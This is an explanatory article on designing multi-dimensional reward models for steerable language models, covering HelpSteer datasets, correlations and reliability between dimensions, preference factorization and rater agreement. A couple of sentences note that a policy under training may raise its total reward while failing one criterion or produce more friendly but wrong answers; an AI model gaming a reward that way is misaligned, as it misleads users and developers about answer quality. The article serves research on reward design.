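# How Many Reward Dimensions a Steerable Language Model Should Expose, and Whether They Should Vary by Task

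## What a reward dimension is and what it means to expose one

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Training on a very large body of text makes it fluent. Developers then train it further to give answers people want, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge sample answers, and a separate model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then adjust the language model, called the *policy* during this training, until its answers score well under the reward model.

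A *reward dimension* is a named quality, such as correctness or warmth, on which an answer gets its own score. A reward model may have one dimension or dozens. *Exposing* a dimension means letting a user or developer change its setting, so that the same model can give short answers to one person and long ones to another. Designers have to decide how many dimensions to have and whether a coding question and a personal letter should share them. They have to decide separately how many to show users.

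### From ratings to a trained policy

NVIDIA has published one such pipeline nearly in full. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 raters read two answers to each prompt and scored both from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer. NVIDIA and its contractor threw out roughly half of the ratings for disagreement or poor quality, which left 21,362 rated answers to 10,681 prompts.

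Their reward model started as an ordinary language model. The team added a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into five numbers, and trained it to bring those numbers close to the raters' scores.

Other reward models learn from comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that answer A beats answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. Adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. As Wang and colleagues point out, an answer that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. A steering slider with fixed marks needs scores that mean the same thing from prompt to prompt, and ratings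 on a common scale come closer to that than comparisons do.

AI judges can replace human judges. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three large models compare pairs of answers to questions about images. They kept the roughly 321,000 pairs on which all three models agreed with the preference already recorded.

Once the reward model is trained, the policy writes answers to a set of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. NVIDIA used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model.

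### One score or several

PPO needs a single number for each answer. A reward model with a *scalar* reward produces that number directly. With a *vector* reward there are K separate scores, and somebody has to combine them, usually with a weighted sum:

r = Σ w_k r_k = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Here r_k is the answer's score on dimension k and w_k is the weight of that dimension. For HelpSteer2 the sum was 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. Losing one point of correctness lowers the sum by 0.8 and gaining two points of coherence raises it by 0.9, so an answer with an extra mistake can score higher if it reads much more clearly. This is *compensation*, and any weighted sum with positive weights allows it. It was probably rare in the HelpSteer2 data, where most answers were already coherent (3.6 out of 4 on average).

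One reason to keep the scores separate is that people have different preferences. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, object that scalar rewards can reflect users' preferences only on average. If half of the users want two lines and the other half want two pages, a single overall score means the same compromise for everyone. With a vector of scores, a developer can change the weights for each group without changing the reward model.

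Changing the weights, however, does not affect a policy that has already finished training, so steering at the moment of use requires another mechanism. Adams and colleagues propose setting a desired value between 0 and 1 for each attribute. A language model scores each candidate answer on every attribute, and the system picks the candidate whose scores are closest to the desired values.

Their list contains targets, which set how much of a quality the user wants, rather than weights, which set how much that quality counts. The difference hardly matters for correctness, since nobody asks for less of it. It does matter for verbosity, because someone who wants a two-line reply cares a lot about length but wants very little of it. "Turning up" a dimension could mean raising its target or its weight, so a designer has to pick one.

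The weights on the dimensions can be fixed or vary by prompt. *HelpSteer2* gave correctness a weight of 0.8 on every prompt. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an idealized alternative in which both the dimensions and their weights depend on the prompt and the answers being compared, and irrelevant dimensions get a weight near zero. This is a theoretical account of how people judge, and building a model that finds the right weights for each prompt is a further problem.

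### SteerLM and the first HelpSteer

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, gave users targets to set. Earlier researchers had conditioned chatbots on a single emotion or conversational style in narrow tasks; SteerLM applied several attributes at once to open-ended conversation. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns from human labels to predict an answer's attributes.
2. That model labels further collections of conversations.
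3. The developers train a language model to reproduce each answer, given the prompt and the answer's labels.
4. They sample new answers with quality set to the maximum, label those with the scores they in fact earn, and train once more.

This method does not maximize a reward at any step. The model trains on labeled answers, and poor answers are useful because they carry low labels. Someone then writes the desired labels into the prompt, and the model produces the kind of answer that had those labels in training.

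The original attributes were quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humor and inappropriateness. Later in 2023, *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the five that NVIDIA kept for HelpSteer2. Helpfulness is overall usefulness. Correctness covers both truth and completeness, so an answer that leaves out part of the task scores lower. Coherence means that the answer is clear and doesn't contradict or repeat itself. Complexity runs from language a child can follow to an expert's language. Verbosity runs from terse to long-winded, relative to what the prompt calls for.

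The resulting model used these five and four of the older attributes. NVIDIA's developer guide, *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, shows the control as a line of nine names and values, including "humor:0" and "verbosity:4". Each value is a whole number from 0 to 4, according to NVIDIA's model card.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated two of the nine settings. Raising verbosity increased the average answer from 422 characters to 1,125. Raising complexity moved the reading level only from about grade 8.5 to grade 9.1, a change many readers might not notice. The demonstration gives one measurement per setting, so it doesn't show whether accuracy or anything else also changed. There is better evidence that the labels helped training. Leaving out any one of the five lowered the model's MT Bench score from 7.54 to between 6.92 and 7.17. MT Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades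 from 1 to 10. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still trains a SteerLM-style model as one of its baselines.

### Four different counts

"How many dimensions does it have?" has at least four answers for any one system:

- **Annotated:** the qualities for which people or AI judges supplied labels.
- **Learned:** the qualities for which the reward model outputs a score.
- **Active:** the qualities that count towards the score of the prompt at hand.
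- **Exposed:** the controls that a user or developer can set.

| System | Annotated | Learned | Active for one prompt | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM, Dong and colleagues | 13 | 7 | no combined score | 7 |
| HelpSteer2 with PPO, Wang and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Image-question reward model, Chen and colleagues | 21 | 21 | 3 | 0 |

The columns differ for several reasons. Dong and colleagues had 13 labels to choose from and dropped several, such as hate speech and the leaking of personal information, because nobody should be able to turn those up. In HelpSteer2, the reward model learned complexity and verbosity, although neither enters the training reward. Wang and colleagues argue that this still helps, since a model that has to predict length separately is less likely to mistake length for quality. Even "annotated" can mislead, because the judges that Chen and colleagues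 used tagged each example with only the three most relevant of the 21 dimensions.

A product can expose far fewer controls than the number of dimensions its reward model was trained on. Suppose a company defined 21 qualities for text, had judges label them, trained a reward model on all of them and used three for any given prompt. Suppose it then offered the four style settings that ChatGPT gained in December 2025, which Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* gives as warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. The company would have 21 annotated dimensions and 4 exposed controls. It could fix everything else itself, or let one control change several weights together, so that "warmth" raised both tact and friendliness. An outsider who knew one of the two numbers could infer little about the other.

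### Three designs and two prompts

A design with a few universal axes scores every answer on the same qualities, whatever the task. The HelpSteer datasets are the template for this design. Wang and colleagues chose correctness and coherence because they considered both critical on all tasks, but they also write that what makes an answer helpful may vary a good deal between applications. Humor, for example, can improve a story but harm a business letter.

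A **long fixed list** contains perhaps twenty qualities that the designers write down in advance. Usually a learned step called *gating* then picks or weights the ones that suit the prompt, as in Chen and colleagues' system, but the list itself never changes.

Some criteria are specific to a kind of task. *LexReward* (2026) trains reward models for three dimensions of legal writing, which it labels element, style and chain. Other criteria are specific to a single prompt, and a list of these, usually with weights, is called a *prompt-specific rubric*. *RubricRM* (2026) trains a model to produce the dimensions, weights and scores separately for each comparison of generated or edited images.

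Two prompts show the differences. In the first, a programmer pastes in code and writes "make this Python function faster". The function removes duplicates from a list by checking each item against every item it has kept, so doubling the length of a long list with few repeats roughly quadruples the time. In the second, somebody writes that their father died on Sunday and asks for help telling their manager. The entries below are illustrations, and the long list they draw on is invented because Chen and colleagues' list deals with images.

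| Design | The Python function | The bereavement message |
|---|---|---|
| A few universal axes | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | the same five |
| A long fixed list, three active | correctness, execution speed, readability of code | warmth, tact, brevity |
| Task-specific criteria | passes the existing tests; runs faster on large inputs; is readable | suits a workplace; treats the loss with care |
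| Prompt-specific rubric | returns the items in their original order; running time grows in step with the length of the list; explains the change in a sentence | says who died and when; makes one clear request, such as days off; adds no medical detail that the user did not give |

A common quick fix for the Python function is to convert the list to a set, which removes duplicates but may change the order of the items. The prompt-specific rubric lists this error. On the universal axes, it counts against correctness if the rater notices it. HelpSteer2 filtered out prompts containing snippets of popular programming languages because its raters lacked coding expertise, so they would never have seen this error. The reward model will still give a correctness score to any code it receives.

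A stiff form letter about the bereavement could earn full marks for correctness and coherence. Its coldness could lower only the broad helpfulness score, and a developer could not tell from that score what was wrong. With the long list, warmth gets its own score, but only if somebody thought to include it when drawing up the list and the gating step selects it for this prompt.

The designs also differ in what a user could control. A warmth setting would work with the long list, but if the gating step gives warmth a weight of zero on the Python prompt, changing the setting does nothing there unless it overrides the gate. "Returns the items in their original order" could not be a permanent setting because it wouldn't apply to the next prompt. A user might edit such a rubric for one request, but the edit would not carry over from chat to chat as a preference does.

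### What a designer has to weigh

Each added dimension should contribute something the existing ones don't, and giving it a new name does not guarantee that. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.94. Raters may also disagree about what a dimension means, their time costs money, and a quality that few prompts call for leaves the reward model few examples to learn from. During training, a policy may raise its total reward while failing on one criterion. Giving a dimension more weight does not reliably improve it either. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), weighted rewards failed to improve the dimension they emphasized.

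A finer set of dimensions, however, might let someone change the tone of an answer without changing its content, and criteria written for one prompt can specify faults that raters using a general axis would have to notice themselves. Whether these benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends partly on the task and partly on how many settings people are willing to read, understand and adjust.

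## When two dimensions measure the same thing

A reward dimension is redundant if an answer's other scores predict its score on that dimension about as well as a new group of raters could. Sometimes this happens because the definitions overlap. HelpSteer2 defines helpfulness as overall usefulness, and a wrong answer is seldom useful, so helpfulness and correctness had to overlap. In other cases, two separate qualities happen to occur together. A weak model's rambling answers may also be its wrong answers, but a better model might ramble while getting everything right, and its coherence and correctness scores would then differ.

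### Correlations in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

The usual first check is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two scores rise in exact step, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. Wang and colleagues published each dimension's correlation with helpfulness for both of NVIDIA's datasets:

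| Dimension | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness accounts for 89% of the variation in correctness (0.943 squared) and for less than 1% of the variation in verbosity.

The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2, and Wang and colleagues think this is likely because stronger models wrote the answers. Average coherence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4, and its standard deviation fell from 0.77 to 0.65. Raters had fewer incoherent answers to mark down, so helpfulness scores depended more on correctness. The rating procedure probably contributed too. One person rated each HelpSteer answer, while at least three rated each HelpSteer2 answer, and combining ratings reduces the noise that lowers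 correlations. Less noise can't be the whole explanation, because the other three correlations fell.

The correlation between two qualities depends on which answers are rated. Coherence predicted helpfulness fairly well in 2023 and noticeably less well in 2024, although the rating guidelines were largely the same.

### Telling two scores apart

Helpfulness scores explain 89% of the variation in correctness scores, and some of the remaining 11% is rating error. A designer who wants to keep both dimensions needs to know whether gaps between an answer's two scores, such as a 3 for helpfulness and a 2 for correctness, would reappear with different raters.

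Test theorists use *reliability* for the share of the variation in a score that isn't error. The reliability of the difference between two scores x and y is

r_diff = ((r_xx + r_yy)/2 − r_xy) / (1 − r_xy)

where r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two scores and r_xy is the correlation between them. The formula is easy to derive. Put both scores on a scale with variance 1, and their difference has variance 2(1 − r_xy). If the errors in the two scores are independent, the error variance of the difference is (1 − r_xx) + (1 − r_yy). Subtract that from the total variance, divide by the total, and the formula follows.

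We can use HelpSteer2's agreement figures as estimates of the reliabilities. They are Cohen's kappa values, weighted so that large disagreements count more, and Wang and colleagues obtained them after heavy filtering for agreement. The figures are for single raters, and an average of three ratings is more reliable. If one rating has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For helpfulness, the single-rater figure is 0.791, so the reliability of an average of three is 3 × 0.791 / (1 + 2 × 0.791), or 0.92.

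| Dimension | Agreement, single raters | Reliability, three raters | Reliability of difference from helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.791 | 0.92 | n/a |
| Correctness | 0.793 | 0.92 | −0.41 |
| Coherence | 0.428 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Complexity | 0.427 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

When an answer's verbosity score is high relative to its helpfulness score, the gap is mostly real. The gap between coherence and helpfulness is also mostly real, but noisier. But a reliability of −0.41 is impossible, because reliability is a share of variance and can't be negative, so at least one of the assumptions used to calculate it must be false.

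The calculation treats weighted kappa as a measure of rater reliability, though it usually only approximates the standard measures. However, the reliability of a single rating would have to be about 0.85 instead of 0.79 to bring the result up to zero, and filtering for agreement has more likely made the published figures too high than too low. The calculation also assumes the correlations are between averaged ratings. If they are between single ratings, the result is about −2.6, which is even further from a possible value.

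The assumption of independent errors is much more doubtful. A rater who likes an answer may score it higher on both helpfulness and correctness, which psychologists call a halo effect. The HelpSteer2 figures are possible only if raters' errors on the two dimensions correlate at about 0.3 or more.

The difference between helpfulness and correctness scores may be more than noise, because errors that push both scores the same way cancel in the subtraction. If the errors correlated at 0.6, the difference would have a reliability of about 0.44. The published averages aren't enough to tell. A direct check would be to subtract each rater's correctness score from their helpfulness score and see whether raters agree on the result.

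### When a subscore is worth reporting

Examination boards have a similar problem. A mathematics test yields a total mark, but schools would also like separate marks for algebra and geometry. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes reporting a separate mark only if it predicts the student's true score on that topic better than the total mark does. The true algebra score, for example, is the average mark the student would get over endless versions of the algebra questions.

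He measures each prediction by how much it reduces the mean squared error compared with guessing the average for everybody. For the algebra mark, this reduction equals the mark's reliability. For the total, it equals the squared correlation between the total and the true algebra score.

The rule can be applied to HelpSteer2 if helpfulness is treated as the total, although raters score helpfulness directly instead of adding it up from the other dimensions. If rating errors are independent, the reduction from using helpfulness is its squared correlation with the other dimension, divided by that dimension's reliability. Coherence passes easily, because its own rating achieves a reduction of 0.69 and helpfulness only 0.36. Verbosity also passes, with 0.78 for its own rating and less than 0.01 for helpfulness. Correctness fails, because its own rating achieves 0.92 and helpfulness 0.97. Taken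 literally, this means that the helpfulness score is a better guide to how correct an answer is than the correctness rating.

That last result assumes that raters' errors on the two dimensions are independent, which is probably not true of HelpSteer2. If the errors correlate at 0.6, the figure for helpfulness drops to 0.87 and correctness passes. Coherence and verbosity pass by such wide margins that the assumption hardly matters for them.

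In *How Often Do Subscores Have Added Value?* (2010), Sandip Sinharay applied Haberman's rule to real and simulated tests. He found that to pass, subscores generally needed around 20 questions each and correlations with one another below roughly 0.85 after correction for measurement error. A weighted average of the subscore and the total passed more often than the subscore alone. Developers of reward models could likewise estimate correctness partly from the helpfulness rating.

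### How few dimensions predict people's choices

The HelpSteer team chose its five dimensions in advance. Other researchers have started from people's choices between answers and asked how many dimensions it takes to predict those choices.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild the numerical representation of a text from a few features at a time, so that each feature tends to match something a person could describe. Across seven datasets, a small number of these features account for most of the signal about which answer people prefer. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies the same approach to six datasets and puts the number at 5 to 10. One of its features is whether an answer has several paragraphs under headers, which is far narrower than "helpfulness".

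These counts depend on which pairs of answers are in the data. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both answers in nearly every pair are accurate, accuracy will predict few choices, however much the raters care about it.

People also differ, so a system that serves them individually may need more dimensions than one that serves the average user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) models each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared base functions. The researchers don't name these functions beforehand. They arrange users' choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, then look for a small set of functions that reproduces those choices. The system works out a new user's weights from that user's choices on some of these comparisons.

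On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from about 1,500 people around the world, accuracy improved little beyond six base functions. The singular values of the training data, which measure how much each additional dimension contributes, flattened at about the same point.

The number six may not be a fact about human taste. Each new user supplied 40 answers, and estimating the weights of more base functions takes more answers. PRISM also had too little overlap between users for the method to work, so the researchers added choices from language models playing the users, to reach 50 per prompt. The number may therefore partly reflect how a language model represents differences between people. In a separate test of the method, 28 volunteers preferred the personalized answer to GPT-4o's default in 67% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). That test used base functions from a different,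 synthetic dataset, so it doesn't bear on the number six. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also objects that such methods treat each user's estimated weights as exact.

Even if six is the right number of dimensions, the analysis doesn't determine which six. Shenfeld and colleagues note that one can mix the base functions differently, adjust every user's weights to compensate, and get exactly the same predictions, so a designer can't simply read off six controls and label them.

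Another analysis supports both a very low count and a very high one. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 550,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, they subtracted the internal representation of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction can serve as a reward model.

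The first component alone did as well as a conventional reward model with a single score. With the smaller of the two reward models that Luo and colleagues started from, it scored 73.5% on RewardBench, a set of test comparisons, and the conventional model scored 73.3%. That suggests one dimension is enough, at least for average accuracy. On comparisons about humor, however, the tenth component was right 96.4% of the time and the conventional model 69.0%. Luo and colleagues picked this component as the best of 100 on the same test questions, which inflates its score.

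Their second experiment, which is fairer, used five example comparisons from each category to set weights on 100 components. Average accuracy over humor and four other categories rose from 71.4% to 90.0%. But 100 random directions, weighted the same way, reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from having many different scores to choose from. The random directions helped much less with a larger model. Accuracy kept improving up to about 100 components, although fewer could work better with just three examples.

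These counts are compatible because a single dimension can predict the average choice in a mixed set of comparisons, even though a system may need dozens to adapt to humor in one case and scientific rigor in another.

### Why a high correlation does not justify merging

Two dimensions that correlate strongly may still be worth keeping separate, because a correlation averages over all the answers and the two may differ in an important way on only a few of them.

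Suppose two scores are identical on 99 answers out of 100, and the hundredth answer gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness, perhaps because it is a clear and friendly explanation that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. With the mean and spread of HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, the two scores would correlate at about 0.95, slightly higher than the actual correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness. The actual correlation is therefore compatible with complete disagreement on one answer in a hundred or with small random differences on all of them, and we would need the individual ratings to tell which.

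Principal components share this weakness, because a difference that shows up in few pairs adds little variance and so ranks low among the components. In Luo and colleagues' results, the conventional single-score model was right on 94.4% of RewardBench's ordinary chat comparisons but only 46.7% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The 100 weighted components reached 65.0% on the hard comparisons after 15 examples.

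Training a policy adds another risk because it changes the mix of answers. If friendly but wrong answers earn a high merged score, the policy may produce more of them, and the two dimensions will no longer correlate as they did before.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing reward models represent separate qualities. They froze each model and trained a small classifier on its internal state to recognize harmlessness and the five HelpSteer dimensions. No reward model ranked high on all six, which fits the idea that an overall score can lose particular qualities. This is weak evidence about merging dimensions, though, because they measured the classifiers' accuracy and not the correlations between dimensions. Several models also have exactly the same accuracy, such as 90.9% for complexity, which could mean that the classifier always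 gave the most common label.

### Correlated labels can still help training

A dimension that fails Haberman's rule might still improve the overall score. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that produces an overall score and several attribute scores from a shared base. They trained the overall score on comparisons and the attribute scores on ratings such as HelpSteer2's. Both kinds of training adjust the base.

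Their argument is that ratings of correctness or coherence also carry information about overall quality when the two are correlated. Statisticians measure how much a dataset reveals about a model's parameters by its Fisher information, I. In the proof, training on both kinds of label gives

I_both = I_overall + Δ

where Δ is the attributes' contribution, which is positive if they correlate with overall quality. More information means that the estimated parameters vary less from one training sample to another, so the expected error of the overall score falls.

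The proof is less specific to correlated attributes than it looks, because the terms in Δ are squares and a negatively correlated attribute could contribute as much as a positively correlated one. A more serious problem is that the sum includes each attribute's own noise but omits errors that attributes share. If a rater's general impression affects both the helpfulness and correctness ratings, the second rating partly repeats the error in the first, and the gain shrinks.

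The method helped in the experiments. With 40,000 comparisons plus HelpSteer2, the overall score of a two-billion-parameter model averaged 71.0 on RewardBench, compared with 64.2 for ordinary training on the comparisons alone and 69.5 for the best competing method. Part of the improvement may come from the additional human ratings. In a more even test, both kinds of label came from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT models had scored on several attributes, and the average rose from 52.9 to 56.4.

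Correctness is closely related to helpfulness, but Zhang and colleagues didn't remove it alone to test whether it contributed anything extra. The closest evidence is from the first HelpSteer, where dropping any one of the five attributes, including correctness, lowered the SteerLM model's benchmark score. A developer might therefore keep both as training labels but not give users a separate setting for each, since two settings that move together add little control.

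## How reliably people and AI judges rate many dimensions, and at what cost

A dimension that measures something new is still of little use if two people score the same answer differently on it, because a reward model trained on those scores learns partly from noise. Each dimension also takes time for people to rate, or computing time if an AI judge rates it.

### How kappa works

Two raters who guess will sometimes give the same score, so the share of answers they agree on overstates how well they agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

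κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Suppose two raters each pass 50 out of 100 answers and agree on 80. By chance they would agree on half (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If the answers are better and each rater passes 80 of them, chance agreement rises to 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the raters still agree on 80 answers, kappa falls to 0.375, even though they disagree as often as before.

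On a scale from 0 to 4, a one-point disagreement matters less than a four-point one. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues therefore used a version of kappa that squares the gap between the two scores:

κ_w = 1 − (mean squared gap between two raters) / (mean squared gap expected by chance)

A gap of four points then counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

### What it took to reach HelpSteer2's agreement figures

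Wang and colleagues published the agreement at three stages of the project:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The roughly 1,000 raters (up from 200 for the first HelpSteer) also marked each answer as safe or unsafe and ticked boxes for particular faults, such as missing information. Three people rated each answer at first. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. Each answer had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that about one in five needed the two extra raters.

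Between the first and second stages, NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, clarified the guidelines on points such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation. Reviewers checked every rating at least twice. The contractor dropped raters who often disagreed with the others, and the team kept only the three ratings of each answer that were closest together. Finally, the team removed the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. The finished dataset contains about 64,000 sets of scores, three for each answer. Only about half of all ratings were kept, so the team probably discarded a similar number.

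Discarding ratings that disagree raises kappa even if nobody rates any better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters said which of two answers to each prompt they preferred, and how strongly, on a scale from −3 to 3. Kappa for these raw preferences was 0.489, and filtering alone raised it to 0.878. The researchers first kept the three closest ratings per prompt and dropped the 10% of prompts where even those were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. They then dropped the 22% of samples where the average preference rounded to zero, which raised it to 0.878.

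HelpSteer2's improvement also reflects clearer guidelines, but the published figures don't separate the two causes. A team starting to collect ratings should expect results closer to the first row of the table and should budget for about two ratings for every one it keeps.

### Why agreement differs by dimension

Coherence has a low kappa partly because nearly all the answers were coherent. As in the pass/fail example, a narrow range of scores raises the agreement expected by chance.

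We can estimate how much this matters by converting kappa into the typical gap between two raters, measured as the square root of the mean squared difference between their scores. If both raters' scores have the same variance σ², the mean squared difference expected by chance is 2σ², so the actual one is 2σ²(1 − κ). The published standard deviations are for averages of three ratings, which vary less than single ratings, so we get σ² by dividing the published variance by (1 + 2κ)/3. The typical gap is then about 0.88 points for coherence, 0.89 for helpfulness, and between 0.86 and 0.95 for the other three dimensions. Without this correction, the gaps are smaller and coherence has the smallest.

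In the final data, raters disagreed no more about coherence than about helpfulness. The answers differed less in coherence, so the same amount of disagreement obscured more of the real difference between them. Adding some incoherent answers to the set would probably raise the kappa for coherence more than further work on the definition would.

Vague definitions probably mattered earlier in the project, since kappa for coherence more than doubled while the team was settling edge cases. Verbosity is also hard to judge because it is relative to the prompt. A rater has to imagine the expected answer before deciding whether the actual one is too long.

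Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can disagree because of personal preference rather than because they misunderstood the task. Filtering removes both kinds of disagreement, which may be reasonable for a single reward that serves everybody, since it leaves cleaner data. But a steerable model needs data on where people's tastes differ, such as ratings of an answer that some raters found too long and others found about right. A team that plans to offer user settings should keep the individual ratings, including those it leaves out of the main reward model.

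The last filtering step used only the helpfulness ratings, yet it raised kappa for correctness almost as much as for helpfulness (by 0.078, compared with 0.085). Kappa rose by 0.041 for coherence and by about 0.01 each for complexity and verbosity. Raters who disagreed about an answer's helpfulness therefore tended to disagree about its correctness too. The halo effect that HelpSteer2's correlations suggested would produce this pattern, but so would one rater noticing a factual error that the others missed.

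The guidelines include worked examples meant to prevent spillover. In one, a prompt asks for ways to prevent and treat eczema, and the answer blames the condition on a tainted body and soul. The answer's sample ratings are 0 for correctness but 3 out of 4 for coherence, because the sentence is clear even though the claim is nonsense.

### How much one rater can handle

HelpSteer2 cut the number of answers per prompt from four to two to reduce raters' workload, but it kept all five dimensions. The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (Council of Europe, 2001) advises that more than four or five categories start to overload an assessor and that seven is about the upper limit. This is a rule of thumb for people who score speech or writing, and the limit may be higher for raters who read chatbot answers at their own pace.

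*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses the standard terms *holistic* scoring, for one overall mark, and *analytic* scoring, for a separate mark on each criterion. Translation researchers have compared methods close to both. In Direct Assessment, a rater gives each translation one score from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained expert marks every error, puts it in a category such as terminology or style, and grades its severity.

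In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested a method in between. Raters mark each error as major or minor without naming its type, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. The test used English-to-German translations from 12 systems and one human translator. Eighteen bilingual speakers and translators rated with the new method, and ten MQM professionals rated with MQM.

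The median time per paragraph, averaged over raters, was 34 seconds for the new method and 49 for MQM. The MQM experts also earned twice as much per hour as the new method's raters, so rating a paragraph with the new method cost about a third as much. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) attributes the saving mainly to leaving out the error categories.

The simpler method ranked the translation systems just as well. Kocmi and colleagues compared both methods with an independent, high-quality MQM study, and each ordered 94.9% of the 78 pairs of systems the same way as that study. Direct Assessment did clearly worse. Raters' overall scores also ranked the systems better than a formula that subtracted five points for each major error and one for each minor error. Looking for specific faults seems to improve an overall judgement, even if raters don't classify the faults or add them up.

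The evidence on consistency is less clear. Scores from two groups of raters correlated at 0.48 when they used the new method and 0.28 when they used MQM, but the two MQM groups had used different software. When the same raters repeated the task two months later, the new method did better than MQM on one correlation measure and worse on another. Raters had trouble reproducing MQM's fine categories. Returning raters marked an overlapping error in only 29% of cases, and gave it the same severity and subcategory in 8%.

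MQM was better at locating errors. The researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, and MQM raters marked the damage 76% of the time, compared with 56% for raters using the new method. But raters using the new method more often scored the damaged translation below the original (86% compared with 78%). The groups also differed in training, so these gaps may not come from the methods alone.

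For a reward model, this suggests asking raters to find faults first and then give a few scores, unless the developers need to know the kind of fault. Training on extra scores doesn't always improve the reward model either. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on all five dimensions and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0 on RewardBench and the five-dimension model scored 92.4, although the five-dimension model was slightly better on hard chat comparisons. In the original HelpSteer, removing any attribute made the SteerLM model worse, so the benefit of extra scores may depend on how developers use them.

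### Narrow questions can be easier to answer

Raters can judge many dimensions without thinking about them all at once. For Sparrow, a chatbot from 2022, DeepMind broke good behaviour down into 23 rules, such as not making threatening statements, and asked raters about each rule separately. Someone checking for threats doesn't need to keep the other 22 rules in mind or decide how a threat should affect an overall harm score. The burden is instead the time it takes to check every rule.

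*PRBench* (2025), which tests AI systems on professional questions, uses yes/no criteria that each cover one aspect of an answer. Independent experts agreed that the criteria were clear and valid 93.9% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often two experts would reach the same verdict on an answer.

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that precise wording helps people. The researchers damaged texts in specific ways, such as by adding spelling mistakes, and asked 40 people which qualities each change should affect. With detailed definitions, people's answers matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time. People given shorter definitions matched them less often and agreed less with one another.

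Yes/no criteria can still be hard to judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had two AI judges check research reports against 931 yes/no criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on about 15% of the criteria concerning lists and depth of coverage, but on 28% of those concerning critical analysis. "Names three competing theories" is a much narrower criterion than "evaluates the theories critically".

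High raw agreement on yes/no criteria can also be misleading. In another of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the judge Gemini 3 Flash exactly matched the reference label 87% of the time for factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, but only 38% to 58% of the time for four graded criteria. However, kappa was 0.64 for factual accuracy and 0.72 for naturalness, one of the graded criteria. The two kappas aren't strictly comparable, because the one for naturalness gives partial credit for near misses, but they aren't evidence that yes/no criteria are always more reliable.

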